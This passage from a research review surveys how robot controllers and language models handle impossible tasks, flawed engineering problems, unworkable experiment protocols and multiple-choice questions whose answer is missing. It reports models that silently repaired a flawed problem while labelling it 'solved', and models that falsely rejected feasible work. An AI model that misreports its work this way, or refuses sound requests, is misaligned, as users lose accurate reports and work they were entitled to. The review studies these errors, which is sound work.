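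Scores of zero are odd for questions that begin "Can the robot...?", since random guessing would get about half the verdicts right. Either the models nearly always said "yes", or an answer also had to give the right reason to be scored as correct. A separate error rate on feasible actions might have shown which explanation is right, but Gundawar and colleagues don't report one.

In one of their real-world examples, the question is whether food can go on a plate, and the expected answer is no because the plate is upside down. Yet a robot with a free hand could turn it over. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) treats a similar case as solvable in this way. An older model, Gemma 3 27B, planned to pour into an upside-down bowl, while Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Pro planned to turn the bowl over first.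 Two of the 12 lowest-scoring plans from that study's best set-up were false rejections. In one, the planner couldn't tell which of two objects the user meant and declared the task impossible.

### Teaching a robot to check for missing objects

Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What?*, trained a robot controller to check an instruction before acting. Their method, Instruct-Verify-and-Act, starts from a vision-language-action model, which outputs movements of the robot rather than a written plan. The controller receives a camera image, the instruction and the arm's last five joint positions. It first replies in words, and what happens next depends on the reply:

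- If the named object is there, the controller accepts. It then predicts the path of the gripper and the next movement of the arm.
- If the object is absent but plausible, the controller suggests a replacement. Told to close a safe when the scene has only a jar, it should say that it sees no safe and ask whether the user means the jar.
- If the request is absurd, such as opening "the top elephant", the controller says that it can't find an elephant and stops.

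The team fine-tuned it on 800 simulated runs for each task, mixing false instructions with true ones. They tested it on nine tasks with 25 scenes each, giving one true and one false instruction per scene. The original model caught none of the false instructions, while the fine-tuned model caught all the plausible ones. The paper reports that it also caught 97.8% of the absurd ones, but that figure is the average over both kinds. The paper's results by task average 95.6% for the absurd ones.

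With true instructions, the new controller completed 42.7% of tasks and the original 38.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These tasks serve as feasible controls, but the study doesn't report a false rejection rate, and a failed task could mean either that the controller refused or that the gripper missed. False rejections are probably uncommon, since the original model never objected to an instruction and completed no more tasks.

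A controller only has to match a noun against the things in view to notice that there is no safe, and with nine fixed tasks it can learn what each scene normally contains. Recognizing that a mattress won't fit in the lift also requires comparing the sizes of the two. The six models in the RoboAbstention table objected to 41% of the missing objects but only 9% of the oversized ones. The near-perfect detection in Hsieh and colleagues' study is therefore no evidence that their controller would refuse the mattress.

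Two other studies with feasible controls also concern things the robot can't find or hasn't seen. *VLN-NF* (2026) sends agents to look for objects that may not be in the room, and penalises those that report "not found" without a proper search. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) pairs 1,636 questions a robot lacks the information to answer with 1,636 it can answer. The best model abstained on 42.8% of the unanswerable questions, while people abstained on 91.2%.

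### Physical limits with feasible controls

*ASCII Art Turns LLMs into VLA Controllers* (Jiang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of both errors, using a very simple world. The team trained small models to steer a round gripper across a flat workspace, which text-only models received as a grid of typed characters. A controller can move, grip or declare the task unreachable. To create an impossible scene, the team took a feasible one, computed a route with a conventional path planner, and added obstacles, including a barrier across the route. A second kind of impossible scene had a gap in the barrier that was too narrow for the gripper. Removing the barrier but keeping the other added obstacles produced a cluttered but feasible scene. In a third kind of impossible task, the named object was missing.

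Nine of the 12 controllers declared 95% to 99% of the impossible tasks unreachable, and wrongly rejected 5% to 7% of the feasible ones. For Qwen3-VL-4B the rates were 97.4% and 6.0%, a *d′* of about 3.5, far above anything in the video tests. But these controllers had trained on thousands of labelled scenes of the same kind, and the way the scenes were constructed may reveal the answer. The feasible scenes made this way have no barrier, so a controller could treat any piece of a barrier as a sign of impossibility without comparing the gap with the gripper.

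Most robot controllers have no way to report that a task is impossible, so researchers must judge them by what they do. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eight such controllers valid tasks and altered versions of them, some of which asked for a physically impossible action. When the instruction was impossible, the controllers often ignored it and carried out the familiar original task, completing it in 17% to 68% of runs, compared with 81% to 99% when the instruction was valid.

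The controllers' movements suggest that their lower success rate on the physically impossible versions was not due to refusal. Their approach towards the original object was on average only 14% to 28% smaller than on the valid versions, and their movements were only 6% to 27% weaker. Hou and colleagues call this pattern, in which the robot keeps trying and then fumbles, "failed persistence".

They also tried prompting the controller to check the premises and hold back if something was wrong. Across all kinds of conflict, the controller π0-FAST completed the original task 20.8 points less often under faulty instructions, but its success on valid tasks fell by 38.8 points. For OpenVLA, the drops were 5.4 and 20.2 points. If they had tested only faulty instructions, the prompt would have seemed to improve both controllers' judgment.

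A driving system shows a milder version of this trade-off. *Cartender* (2026) scores how well a spoken or written request fits the road scene and gives low-scoring requests less influence over the car. This cut the execution of infeasible requests from 53.4% to 14.2%. In a separate test, the car fulfilled fewer feasible requests, down from 61.6% to 43.8%. The system also never notifies the passenger that it is ignoring a request.

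## How often do language models reject impossible engineering problems and experiments?

Language models range from rejecting almost none of the impossible engineering problems they are given to rejecting nearly all of them. In the first of Yang and Wang's two studies, from early October 2026, 13 of the 14 models together rejected 72% of the impossible problems and 2% of the feasible ones. When other researchers asked models whether biomedical experiments could work, the models often accepted experiments that could not work and rejected ones that could. Each study includes feasible items, which most of the robot tests lack.

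### Five ways to make a mechanics problem impossible

The 30 twin pairs in the mechanics study come from five families, with six pairs in each.

| Problem | What makes the second version impossible |
|---|---|
| A steel beam on three supports, loaded and then unloaded | The load exceeds the beam's collapse load |
| A beam on a bed that pushes but never pulls | A gauge reading contradicts the lift-off of one end |
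| A curved strip, clamped at both ends, that should snap through like a switch | The curve is too shallow to snap |
| A turbine disk in a spin test | The test speed exceeds the burst speed |
| A disk shrunk tightly on to a shaft | The problem says the fit stays tight after a spin test that loosens it |

The prompt instructed each model to act as an expert mechanical engineer and give several numbers without using tools or the internet. Models could return the status "cannot solve", but the prompt did not warn them that a problem might be flawed.

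The feasible versions are hard too. They combine two kinds of behaviour, such as elastic and plastic deformation, and every standard textbook shortcut gives at least one answer that is off by more than 10%. Yang and Wang kept four of the families partly because Claude Sonnet 5 had failed trial versions of them, so that model's scores are probably worse than if the families had been chosen without regard to its results. The six pairs in each family share one type of flaw, so the 30 impossible problems test only five types.

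### One beam and four replies

The earlier beam with the contradictory gauge is 7.8 m long and carries 130 kN near the middle and 510 kN about 1.6 m from the right end. The heavier load presses the right side into the bed and tips the left end upward. The bed can't pull that end back down, so the left 2.15 m of the beam lifts clear and its tip rises 3.49 mm.

The model has to say which ends lift and give the length still in contact, the largest ground reaction, the largest sagging moment and the uplift. The loads and the stiffness of the bed already determine all five answers. In the feasible version, a gauge at the left end reads 3.49 mm upward, which agrees with the mechanics (and gives away one of the answers). In the impossible version it reads 2.84 mm downward. Four models dealt with that reading differently:

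- GPT-6-Astra calculated the uplift, pointed out the contradiction and returned "cannot solve" with no numbers.
- Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed out the contradiction, but it set the gauge aside, solved the rest and returned "solved".
- Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that the gauge "directly confirms" that the left end stayed in contact. It even noted that a lifted end would not move downward, but it trusted the gauge and never worked out whether the end should lift.
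- Claude Haiku 4.5 used the 2.84 mm as the displacement of the beam's end and built its answers on it.

Only the first reply counts as a rejection, although Fable 5.1's would serve an engineer who reads it far better than Haiku 4.5's.

### The spread between models

All counts below are out of 30. The last column counts the impossible problems for which the reply identified the planted flaw, whatever the reply's status.

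| Model | Impossible, rejected | Feasible, rejected | Feasible, solved | Flaw identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 29 | 0 | 26 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 1 | 18 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 | 0 | 29 | 30 |
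| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22 | 3 | 20 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 | 4 | 19 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 | 0 | 25 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 0 | 16 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Excluding gpt-oss-120b, the models missed 111 rejections and made 8 false ones, so they erred heavily towards acceptance. Opus 4.8 had a *d′* of about 1.4 and a criterion of about 1.4, which means it had some ability to separate possible from impossible cases but was very reluctant to reject any. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b erred towards rejection, but its rejections were the refusals to calculate by hand described earlier.

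Models that solve more feasible problems tend to reject more impossible ones, but not always. On a separate set of 25 feasible problems from the same families, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Opus 4.8 solved 19, yet GPT-5.5 rejected four times as many impossible problems. The gap is just as wide among pairs whose feasible version the model solved. GPT-5.5 rejected the impossible version in 16 of 18 such pairs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 5 of 25. Opus 4.8 could do most of the mechanics but seldom used the result to reject a problem.

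No single type of flaw explains the differences. Excluding gpt-oss-120b, rejection rates by flaw type range only from 62% for the loosened fit to 79% for the shallow strip. Individual models' rates vary much more across types. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all six contradictory gauges and all six overspeeding disks but none of the six loosened fits. Opus 5 rejected all 18 impossible strips, disks and fits but only 5 of the 12 impossible beams. A model's score therefore depends a good deal on which flaws a test includes.

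The number of rejections also varies from day to day. In the later collection, Opus 5 rejected only 12 impossible problems and Opus 4.8 rejected 9, so the gap between them shrank from 16 to 3. Sonnet 5.5 kept its lead over Sonnet 5, although a usage limit cut Sonnet 5's run short. Showing that a newer version rejects more impossible problems therefore requires repeated runs of both versions.

### Easier problems and unchecked premises

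Yang and Wang also wrote 20 pairs of simpler, single-topic problems, each with a feasible version and a flawed one. Even the strongest models often missed the flaw. GPT-5.6-Sol, which had a perfect score on the harder set, rejected 13 of the 20 flawed versions. GPT-6-Astra rejected 16, Opus 5.5 rejected 18 and Opus 5 rejected 8. No model rejected a feasible version.

Seven models solved at least 22 of the 25 hard problems. They had 13 misses on the impossible hard problems, and their replies examined the suspect datum every time. On the simpler set they had 43 misses, and 25 of those replies never examined it. Perhaps solving a hard problem requires calculating the quantity that exposes the flaw, while an easy one can be answered by applying a formula without checking the data. But the two sets contain different flaws. Some of the simpler problems lack a datum they need, which makes them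 undeterminable rather than impossible, so the comparison can't prove that ease caused the difference.

### Misses that state the flaw

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but in 11 of them the model then answered a corrected problem and still reported the original as "solved".

Eight of the 11 repairs are like Fable 5.1's reply about the gauge. In two others, Opus 5 replaced an impossible load with the largest load the beam can carry and calculated what would remain after unloading from that load. In the last, Fable 5.1 treated a supposedly tight fit as loose and returned a pressure of zero. In the one reply that was not a repair, Opus 5 started from the bending moments at collapse but unloaded the beam by the full impossible load, so its result describes a state the beam could never be in.

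An engineer can reasonably ignore a suspicious gauge, as long as they tell the client. Six of the 11 repairs appear in the short "reason" field that accompanies the status, and the other five only in the prose.

Older models failed in less helpful ways. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in 8 of its 23 misses, but in 5 of those 8 it returned numbers for the impossible state. In 14 of the 30 problems, Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have exposed the flaw, but it drew the wrong conclusion each time.

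Two AI raters judged whether each reply "stated the flaw", and a third model settled disagreements. The raters didn't know which model had written which reply, and they agreed closely, but no human expert checked their labels. One rater, Sonnet 5.5, was also one of the three models tested. The evidence for the repairs is stronger, because Yang and Wang could compare the returned numbers with the solution to each corrected problem.

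### Changing "cannot solve" to "flawed"

"Cannot solve" is an awkward label for a model that has just solved a sensible version of the problem. In the later collection, Yang and Wang therefore tested four Claude models with both the original prompt and a second one, in which they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a one-sentence reason. Neither prompt included an instruction to check the problem. Each cell below gives the result for the original prompt first.

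| Model | Impossible, rejected | Feasible, rejected | Feasible, solved | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 0 → 0 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 0 → 2 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 1 → 0 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 0 → 2 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

The new field nearly eliminated missed rejections. The increase in correct rejections was statistically significant for every model except Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve. But three of the four models solved fewer feasible problems. Extra false rejections explain at most two of the five problems that Opus 4.8 lost and none of the four that Sonnet 5.5 lost. The rest had wrong or missing answers. Sonnet 5.5 had no net gain from the new field.

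The word "flawed" may not explain all of the improvement. The list of defect types included "contradictory data" and "physically impossible", which is a strong hint about what to look for. In most of its earlier misses, Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw at all, so the new field probably prompted it to check for flaws as well as giving it a better way to report them.

An explicit warning had a similar effect in an earlier trial with nine of the pairs. The warned prompt told all 14 models to check the statement first, and it also used the new field. Rejections rose from 65% to 94% of the impossible problems and from 4% to 13% of the feasible ones. The difference between the two rates grew from 61 to 81 points, so the models also became better at distinguishing impossible problems from feasible ones.

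### Experiments that can't work

An impossible experiment is harder to spot, because the flaw may be a single detail in a page of competent procedure. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *PHYSDOX*, tested six models on 683 written protocols for measuring signals from the body, such as muscle activity, brain waves and blood pressure. Experts wrote the protocols and gave each one of three labels:

- "Valid" (232 protocols) means that the experiment respects physics and good engineering practice.
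- "Minor issue" (74) means that it would work but reflects poor engineering judgment.
- "Fatal violation" (377) means that it can't be carried out as described.

Two annotators chose the same label for 91.4% of the protocols, and a senior expert settled the rest.

One fatal violation concerns surface electromyography, which records the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin. The signal contains frequencies up to 500 Hz. In the paper's opening example, a model recommends taking 500 samples per second to "optimize power consumption". The sampling theorem requires more than two samples per cycle of the highest frequency, which here means more than 1,000 per second. At 500 samples per second, a 500 Hz wave gets one sample per cycle, always at the same point, so it looks like a constant. A 400 Hz wave produces exactly the same samples as an inverted 100 Hz wave, because

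sin(2π · 400 · *n*/500) = −sin(2π · 100 · *n*/500)

for every sample number *n*. No later processing can recover which of the two was there. A filter could remove everything above 250 Hz before sampling, but the experiment would then lose the upper half of the signal's range.

Of the 377 fatal violations, 33 involve protocols that are clinically unsafe but physically possible. One protocol calls for threading a pressure sensor into the arteries of healthy volunteers while they cycle, which is unethical without a medical reason.

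### Missed flaws and false alarms

The best combination of model and method was DeepSeek V4 Flash with self-consistency, in which the model answers three times and the majority label wins. It scored a macro-F1 of 53.0. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so the 74 minor issues count as much as the 377 fatal violations. Labelling every protocol "fatal" would score 23.7, and a simple keyword search, tuned on the test's own labels, scored 43.0, only ten points below the best result. Minor issues accounted for much of the difficulty, with an F1 score of 31.8.

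With this method, DeepSeek V4 Flash classified 14.9% of the fatal violations as minor issues and 5.3% as valid, so it missed 20.2% in total. The average across all models and methods was 41.6%. GPT-5.5 with self-consistency missed slightly fewer than DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 16.2%.

For valid protocols, Liu and colleagues report an average false-alarm rate of 20.85% across four models, excluding the two from the MiMo family. DeepSeek V4 Flash with self-consistency, which had the best macro-F1, also had the highest false-alarm rate, at 31.9%. These figures count any label other than "valid", including "minor issue". A user who reads "minor issue" as a suggestion can still run the experiment, so the rate of outright false rejection must be lower. The scoring also treats the label inconsistently, because "minor issue" counts as an alarm on a valid protocol but as a miss on a fatally flawed one.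 If any criticism counted as an alarm in both cases, DeepSeek's miss rate would fall to 5.3%.

A bigger problem is that the false alarm rates don't fit the paper's main results. GPT-5.5, answering directly, labelled 368 of the 683 protocols correctly (53.9%), and 313 of those were fatal violations. At most 55 can have been valid protocols, so GPT-5.5 must have wrongly flagged at least 177 of the 232 valid protocols, or 76%. The false alarm analysis counts only 38. The same conflict appears in all 16 combinations of model and method in that analysis, and the main results imply an average false alarm rate of at least 52%. The two analyses may come from different runs, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 20.85% is therefore provisional and may be far too low.

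With that caution, this is how the four methods compare for the four models in the false alarm analysis:

| Method | Fatal violations missed | Valid protocols flagged, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 30.0% | 23.2% |
| Written reasoning first | 33.0% | 24.9% |
| Self-consistency | 26.6% | 20.9% |
| Report from a rule-checking program | 38.7% | 14.4% |

Longer reasoning slightly increased both error rates, though false alarms rose by only 16 cases among 928 verdicts. Self-consistency lowered both rates on average. The rule-checking program reduced false alarms but increased misses. It tests only the limits that software can compute from the protocol, so when it reports no violation, a model may overlook constraints the program never checked. The main results also imply fewer false alarms with the program than with any other method, so that finding probably holds despite the conflict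 in the figures.

People with relevant training caught far more fatal violations than the models, which averaged 58.4%. Two domain experts caught 96.5% and three graduate students caught 93.8%, while people without specialised training caught 50.9%. Non-experts recognised 92% of badly placed sensors but only 18% of sampling errors, so a large part of the task depends on technical knowledge. The paper doesn't report how often any of these people flagged a valid protocol, so it doesn't show whether the experts were also better at accepting sound experiments.

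### Scaffold bias

Liu and colleagues attribute the missed violations to what they call *scaffold bias*, a model's tendency to take a complete, professional-looking procedure as a sign that the experiment is physically sound. One of their examples is a radar experiment meant to measure breathing and heartbeat from chest movement. The protocol specifies three radar systems, reference sensors, filters and statistical tests. It also lists a metal plate among the basic equipment, and later puts "the 5 mm plate" between the radar and the person. Metal blocks radar waves, so the radar can't detect the chest movement.

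The main statistical evidence comes from 12 types of violation, which Liu and colleagues ranked by how much inference is needed to detect them. They report making this ranking before they saw the models' results. The average gap between experts and models was 49.6 points for the six most implicit types, such as a signal too weak to stand out from noise, and 24.2 points for the six most explicit. The ranking also correlated strongly with the models' miss rates (0.81, where 1 means the order matches perfectly).

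That shows that some violations are harder for models than for experts, but it is weak evidence for scaffold bias. Implicit flaws would be harder for any model that reasons poorly across several sentences, whether or not a professional format affects its judgment. The paper doesn't print the ranking, but the figure of 24.2 matches the six types with the smallest gaps in its detailed results. If those are the explicit types, then sampling errors count as implicit, even though spotting one often requires comparing just two numbers. The radar example isn't typical either, because it belongs to the type that models detected most often, at an average rate of 93.2%.

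The missed cases support the idea a little better. Two annotators studied the 76 fatal violations that DeepSeek V4 Flash missed with self-consistency. In 41 cases, the model failed to identify the problem. In the other 35, it identified the problem but understated its severity, for instance by calling a sampling violation "suboptimal". Scaffold bias could explain these understatements, but so could uncertainty about the line between "minor" and "fatal".

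In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) showed models the design of a published machine learning experiment next to a copy with one methodological flaw, and asked which was sounder. The typical edit changed about 2% of the text. Each pair was shown in both orders, and Claude Opus 5 chose the original both times for 77.9% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. When models chose the flawed copy, they sometimes praised it for being more specific, more open about its choices or closer to common practice. This praise resembles scaffold bias, although the flaws make an experiment uninformative rather than impossible. A direct test would put the same physical flaw in a bare outline and in a polished protocol, and compare how often models miss it.

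### Why the errors lean differently

Differences between models can't fully explain the gap in wrongful rejections, because GPT-5.5 was tested on both tasks. It rejected 1 of 30 feasible mechanics problems (3%) but flagged at least 16% of the valid protocols with every method.

Because the mechanics prompt is a request for numbers, a model has to depart from the request to reject the problem. Ordinary requests seem to produce the same imbalance elsewhere. In *RPCBench* (2026), 11 models received requests for recommendations, half of which had a faulty premise. The models wrongly criticised 0.55% of the sound requests and missed about half of the faulty ones. In Yang and Wang's follow-up study, two models accepted impossible designs when giving full answers but rejected every impossible design when asked only whether it was feasible.

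In PhysDox, models instead give a verdict, and two of the three possible verdicts are negative. The task is now to look for faults, so a model that finds a small weakness has a reason to report it. Models also lean towards rejection in code review. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six models judged short programs. They missed about 1% of the faulty programs but rejected 3.7% of the correct ones, which rose to 5.9% when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix.

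Unclear labels can add to the false alarms. Farrag's two false-alarm rates for correct programs were 10.6% and 16.0% before a closer check showed that many of the "correct" programs had real faults. PhysDox may have the same problem, as it acknowledges that the line between "valid" and "minor issue" can be subjective. The mechanics problems have clearer labels because two programs agree on a numerical solution to every feasible one. On those simpler mechanics topics, Yang and Wang also asked 13 models to look for a wrong step in 21 worked solutions and in clean copies of them. Twelve of the models found the error in at least 19 of the 21, and only GPT-5.5 objected to any clean copies, flagging two. Asking a model to look for faults doesn't have to produce many false alarms if the sound items are clearly sound.

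## What changes when the model may answer "none of the above" or "I cannot tell"?

Models decline many more bad questions when the prompt gives them a way to do so. In one study, models answered multiple-choice questions about videos in which none of the listed answers was right, and they almost never pointed this out unprompted. When "None of the above" was offered, they picked it 3% to 61% of the time. The wording of the option can matter as much as its presence, and models also choose it on some questions they could have answered.

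Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, general knowledge, documents and everyday videos, so applying it to physical feasibility takes some inference. The studies that use robot scenes and fog are closer to the question, but they test whether a model can choose or see correctly, not whether it can recognise an impossible state.

### Three answers that tests often merge

"None of these is correct" is a claim about the listed options, "this is impossible" is a claim about the world, and "I cannot tell" is a claim about the evidence or the model's own ability.

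The sofa crate question could list only the crate's 95 cm and 190 cm sides as choices for what goes across the doorway. If the doorway is 90 cm wide, only "none of these" is true, but if it is 80 cm wide, "impossible" is true as well. When a test offers only one of these responses, as GamiBench does with option E, models may use it for all three purposes.

The three options also lead to different mistakes. A model may pick "none of these" on a feasible item because it doesn't recognise the right choice, or "impossible" because it looked for a solution and didn't find one. It can answer "I cannot tell" whenever it finds a question hard, and a weak model can give that answer to every question without saying anything false about the world. "I cannot tell" is also a poor answer to an impossible request, because it would lead the customer with the 80 cm doorway to take a better photograph, even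 though that wouldn't help.

### What an extra option does to guessing

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *κ* of the questions and guesses evenly among the *k* choices on the rest. Its accuracy is

*κ* + (1 − *κ*)/*k*,

which is 70% if *κ* is 60% and there are four choices.

When "none of these" is added as a fifth choice and the right answer stays in the list, a model that still guesses evenly falls to 68% accuracy and falsely rejects 8% of the questions. If it instead picks "none of these" whenever no choice looks right to it, its accuracy falls to 60% and it falsely rejects the other 40%, though its knowledge has not changed. Had the option been "I cannot tell", those 40% of replies would have correctly reported the model's uncertainty.

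Many tests replace the right answer with "none of the above", which keeps the number of choices at *k*. If a model picks this option on every question it could originally answer without guessing, and guesses evenly among the choices on the rest, it should pick the option as often as it got the original questions right. A lower rate means the model either fails to detect that the right answer is missing or avoids the option.

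### Removing the right answer from mathematics questions

In their October 2026 study, Kim and Jung removed the correct choice from each of 1,118 ten-choice mathematics questions. Models lost a point if they picked one of the nine remaining choices, but could reply "ABSTAIN" with no penalty. The nine models picked a wrong choice in 9.9% to 52.2% of their replies. On the questions that each model had answered correctly in all three runs with the full list of choices, the range was 8.6% to 45.5%.

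Every model abstained on the altered questions less often than it had answered the original ones correctly, by 2.4 to 30.3 percentage points. GPT-5 got 98.3% of the original questions right but abstained on 88.4% of the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 got 96.7% right but abstained on 79.3%. Qwen3-8B had the smallest gap, but only 77% of its replies to the altered questions were usable. If the unusable replies count as failures to abstain, its abstention rate drops from 89% to about 68%.

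Two replies from GPT-5-mini to the same question show that a model can calculate the right answer and still pick a wrong one. The question asks for the sum of an infinite series, which is about 1.58198. The model chose 1.581 from the full list of choices. When that choice was removed, it calculated the same sum but picked 1.618 as the closest choice. This choice is more reasonable than it looks, because exam lists do contain rounded values and misprints, and even the official answer of 1.581 was slightly off (the sum rounds to 1.582).

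The other question is how many points a network needs before it must contain either three points that are all connected or two that are not connected. The answer is 3. GPT-5-mini worked this out but found that 3 was not among the choices. It then chose 6 as the intended answer, because 6 is the answer to a better-known problem in which both groups have three points. It had repaired the question without being asked, much as some models repaired impossible mechanics problems.

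A model has to work out the answer before it can notice that the answer is missing. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was told to give no explanation, its accuracy on the original questions fell from 96.5% to 55.4%, and its rate of wrong choices on the altered ones rose from 16.2% to 81.6%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy and rate of wrong choices hardly changed.

The problem may be worse outside mathematics. On 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong choice 46.5% of the time, although it had answered 94.0% of the original versions correctly. Perhaps a nearly correct answer looks more acceptable in history or law than in algebra. But Kim and Jung tested only two models on these questions, and the lists of choices were shorter.

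Earlier studies had found the same problem. Góral and colleagues showed in 2025 that many language models pick one of the choices even when all of them are wrong. In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai and colleagues found that vision-language models that score well on standard picture tests do poorly when the right answer is missing.

None of Kim and Jung's figures includes a false rejection rate, because they never offered "ABSTAIN" alongside the right answer.

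### "If you are unsure" or "if none is correct"

Kim and Jung also varied the instruction that came with the option. In the main version, they told the model to abstain if none of the choices was correct. In another, they told it to abstain if it was unsure. In a third, they gave it only the scoring rule and told it to maximise its expected score. The table shows how often six models picked a wrong choice on questions they had reliably solved.

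| Model | Scoring rule only | "If you are unsure" | "If none is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |

The instruction about being unsure helped little, and three of the six models did slightly or clearly worse with it than with the scoring rule alone. This may be because it doesn't cover cases where a model has calculated a definite sum, such as 1.58198. The instruction about missing answers describes the actual defect in the questions, and it reduced every model's errors.

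The warning also reveals the defect. A user who pastes in a faulty list doesn't know it is faulty, so they won't add such a warning.

The wording mattered far more than the size of the penalty, which changed no model's rate in the last column by more than 1.5 points. The mildness of the penalties, discussed earlier, can't be the whole explanation, because a model certain that no choice is right should abstain under any of them. The remaining errors suggest that models either are unsure of their own answer or don't take the score into account at all.

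### Missing answers in videos and robot scenes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind PhyDetEx, ran a similar test on questions about videos in *When No Answer Is Correct*. They removed the right answer and then either put "None of the above" in its place, allowed models to reply "none" in free text, or asked them to pick an answer as usual. The table shows some of the results for Video-MME, a collection of questions about many kinds of video.

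| Model | Accuracy, full list | Objected unprompted | Replied "none" when allowed | Chose "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimo-VL 7B | 64.3% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 40.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.9% | 2.4% | 43.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 63.7% | 0.0% | 61.7% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 67.0% | 0.7% | 16.2% | 17.4% |
| InternVL3 8B | 66.4% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 11.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.1% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 7.9% |

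On a second collection, EgoSchema, Qwen2-VL chose "None of the above" 3.2% of the time, the lowest rate, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 60.6% of the time, the best result in the study. Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered 72.0% of the original questions correctly, only about 11 points above that rate.

Most of the other models scored well below chance. Video-MME questions have four choices, so random guessing would select "None of the above" 25% of the time. Eight of the 11 models selected it less often than that, so they must have been biased against the option or toward one of the wrong answers.

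The wrong answers do seem to be part of the problem. Most of the open models rejected even fewer lists when the question was about the order or timing of events. InternVL3 never chose "None of the above" on questions about perceiving time, and chose it on 2.8% of those that required reasoning about time. Wang and colleagues compared the text of the choices and found that the wrong answers to these questions resembled the removed correct answer more closely than wrong answers in the rest of the collection did.

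Showing a model more of the video made it better at the original questions but worse at noticing when the correct answer was missing. Gemma 3 12B replied "none" to 24.5% of the altered questions when it saw 8 frames and to 18.4% when it saw 16. Padding the 8 frames to 16 with copies of the last one gave a rate of 23.3%, so the new content mattered more than the length of the input. Wang and colleagues suggest that richer evidence helps a model match an option to the video without making it more critical of the options.

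Asking Qwen3-VL to check each choice against the video helped considerably, raising the rate at which it chose "None of the above" from 17.4% to 48.2%. But its accuracy on the original questions fell from 67.0% to 63.9%, and its replies grew from about 8 tokens (word fragments) to more than 1,000. The original questions didn't include "None of the above" as an option, so the accuracy figures don't show how often it would have drawn the model away from a right answer.

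The nearest equivalent for physical tasks is a stress test in MV-RoboBench, a benchmark from *Seeing Across Views* (Feng, Kang and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark uses pictures taken by several cameras around a robot, and each of its 1,708 questions has five choices. In some questions, the choices are coloured paths drawn over the scene, and only one would let the gripper do the job without a collision. The stress test replaces every right answer with "None of the above".

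A high score on such a test could just reflect a habit of choosing that option. A low score is also hard to interpret, because models do much worse than people even on the ordinary questions. People averaged 91.0% on those, GPT-5 56.4% and GPT-4.1 30.9%, while random choice gave about 20%. A model that can't identify the working path also can't detect that it is missing. The benchmark's standard prompt further encourages picking one of the listed paths by asking for the single best option.

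The robot could still follow the path that was deleted from the list, so a correct "None of the above" wouldn't mean that the task can't be done.

### What a stern warning costs on answerable questions

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested models on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Their benchmark, MM-AQA, has 553 questions about science pictures and 1,526 about long documents. The team made slightly under half of the questions unanswerable by masking part of a picture, removing a page, adding a contradictory note or rewriting the question to ask for something that isn't there.

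The standard prompt doesn't mention abstaining. The strong prompt tells the model to reply "I Don't Know" if it is unsure, and says that any wrong answer could have extremely harmful effects and that the user will go to prison if the system makes mistakes. The table shows the change from the standard prompt to the strong one. The middle column of rates comes from subtracting the abstentions on unanswerable questions from all abstentions, using the published totals.

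| Questions and model | Unanswerable, declined | Answerable, declined | Answerable, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science pictures: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 → 41.7% | 0 → 5% | 60.7 → 59.7% |
| Science pictures: GPT-5 | 4.9 → 37.2% | 1 → 11% | 68.3 → 61.8% |
| Science pictures: Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 4.0 → 18.2% | 1 → 2% | 50.0 → 47.3% |
| Documents: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 71.2% | 2 → 9% | 67.3 → 64.6% |
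| Documents: GPT-5 | 2.0 → 53.5% | 1 → 7% | 62.9 → 61.2% |
| Documents: Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 3.6 → 37.9% | 1 → 7% | 58.2 → 59.8% |

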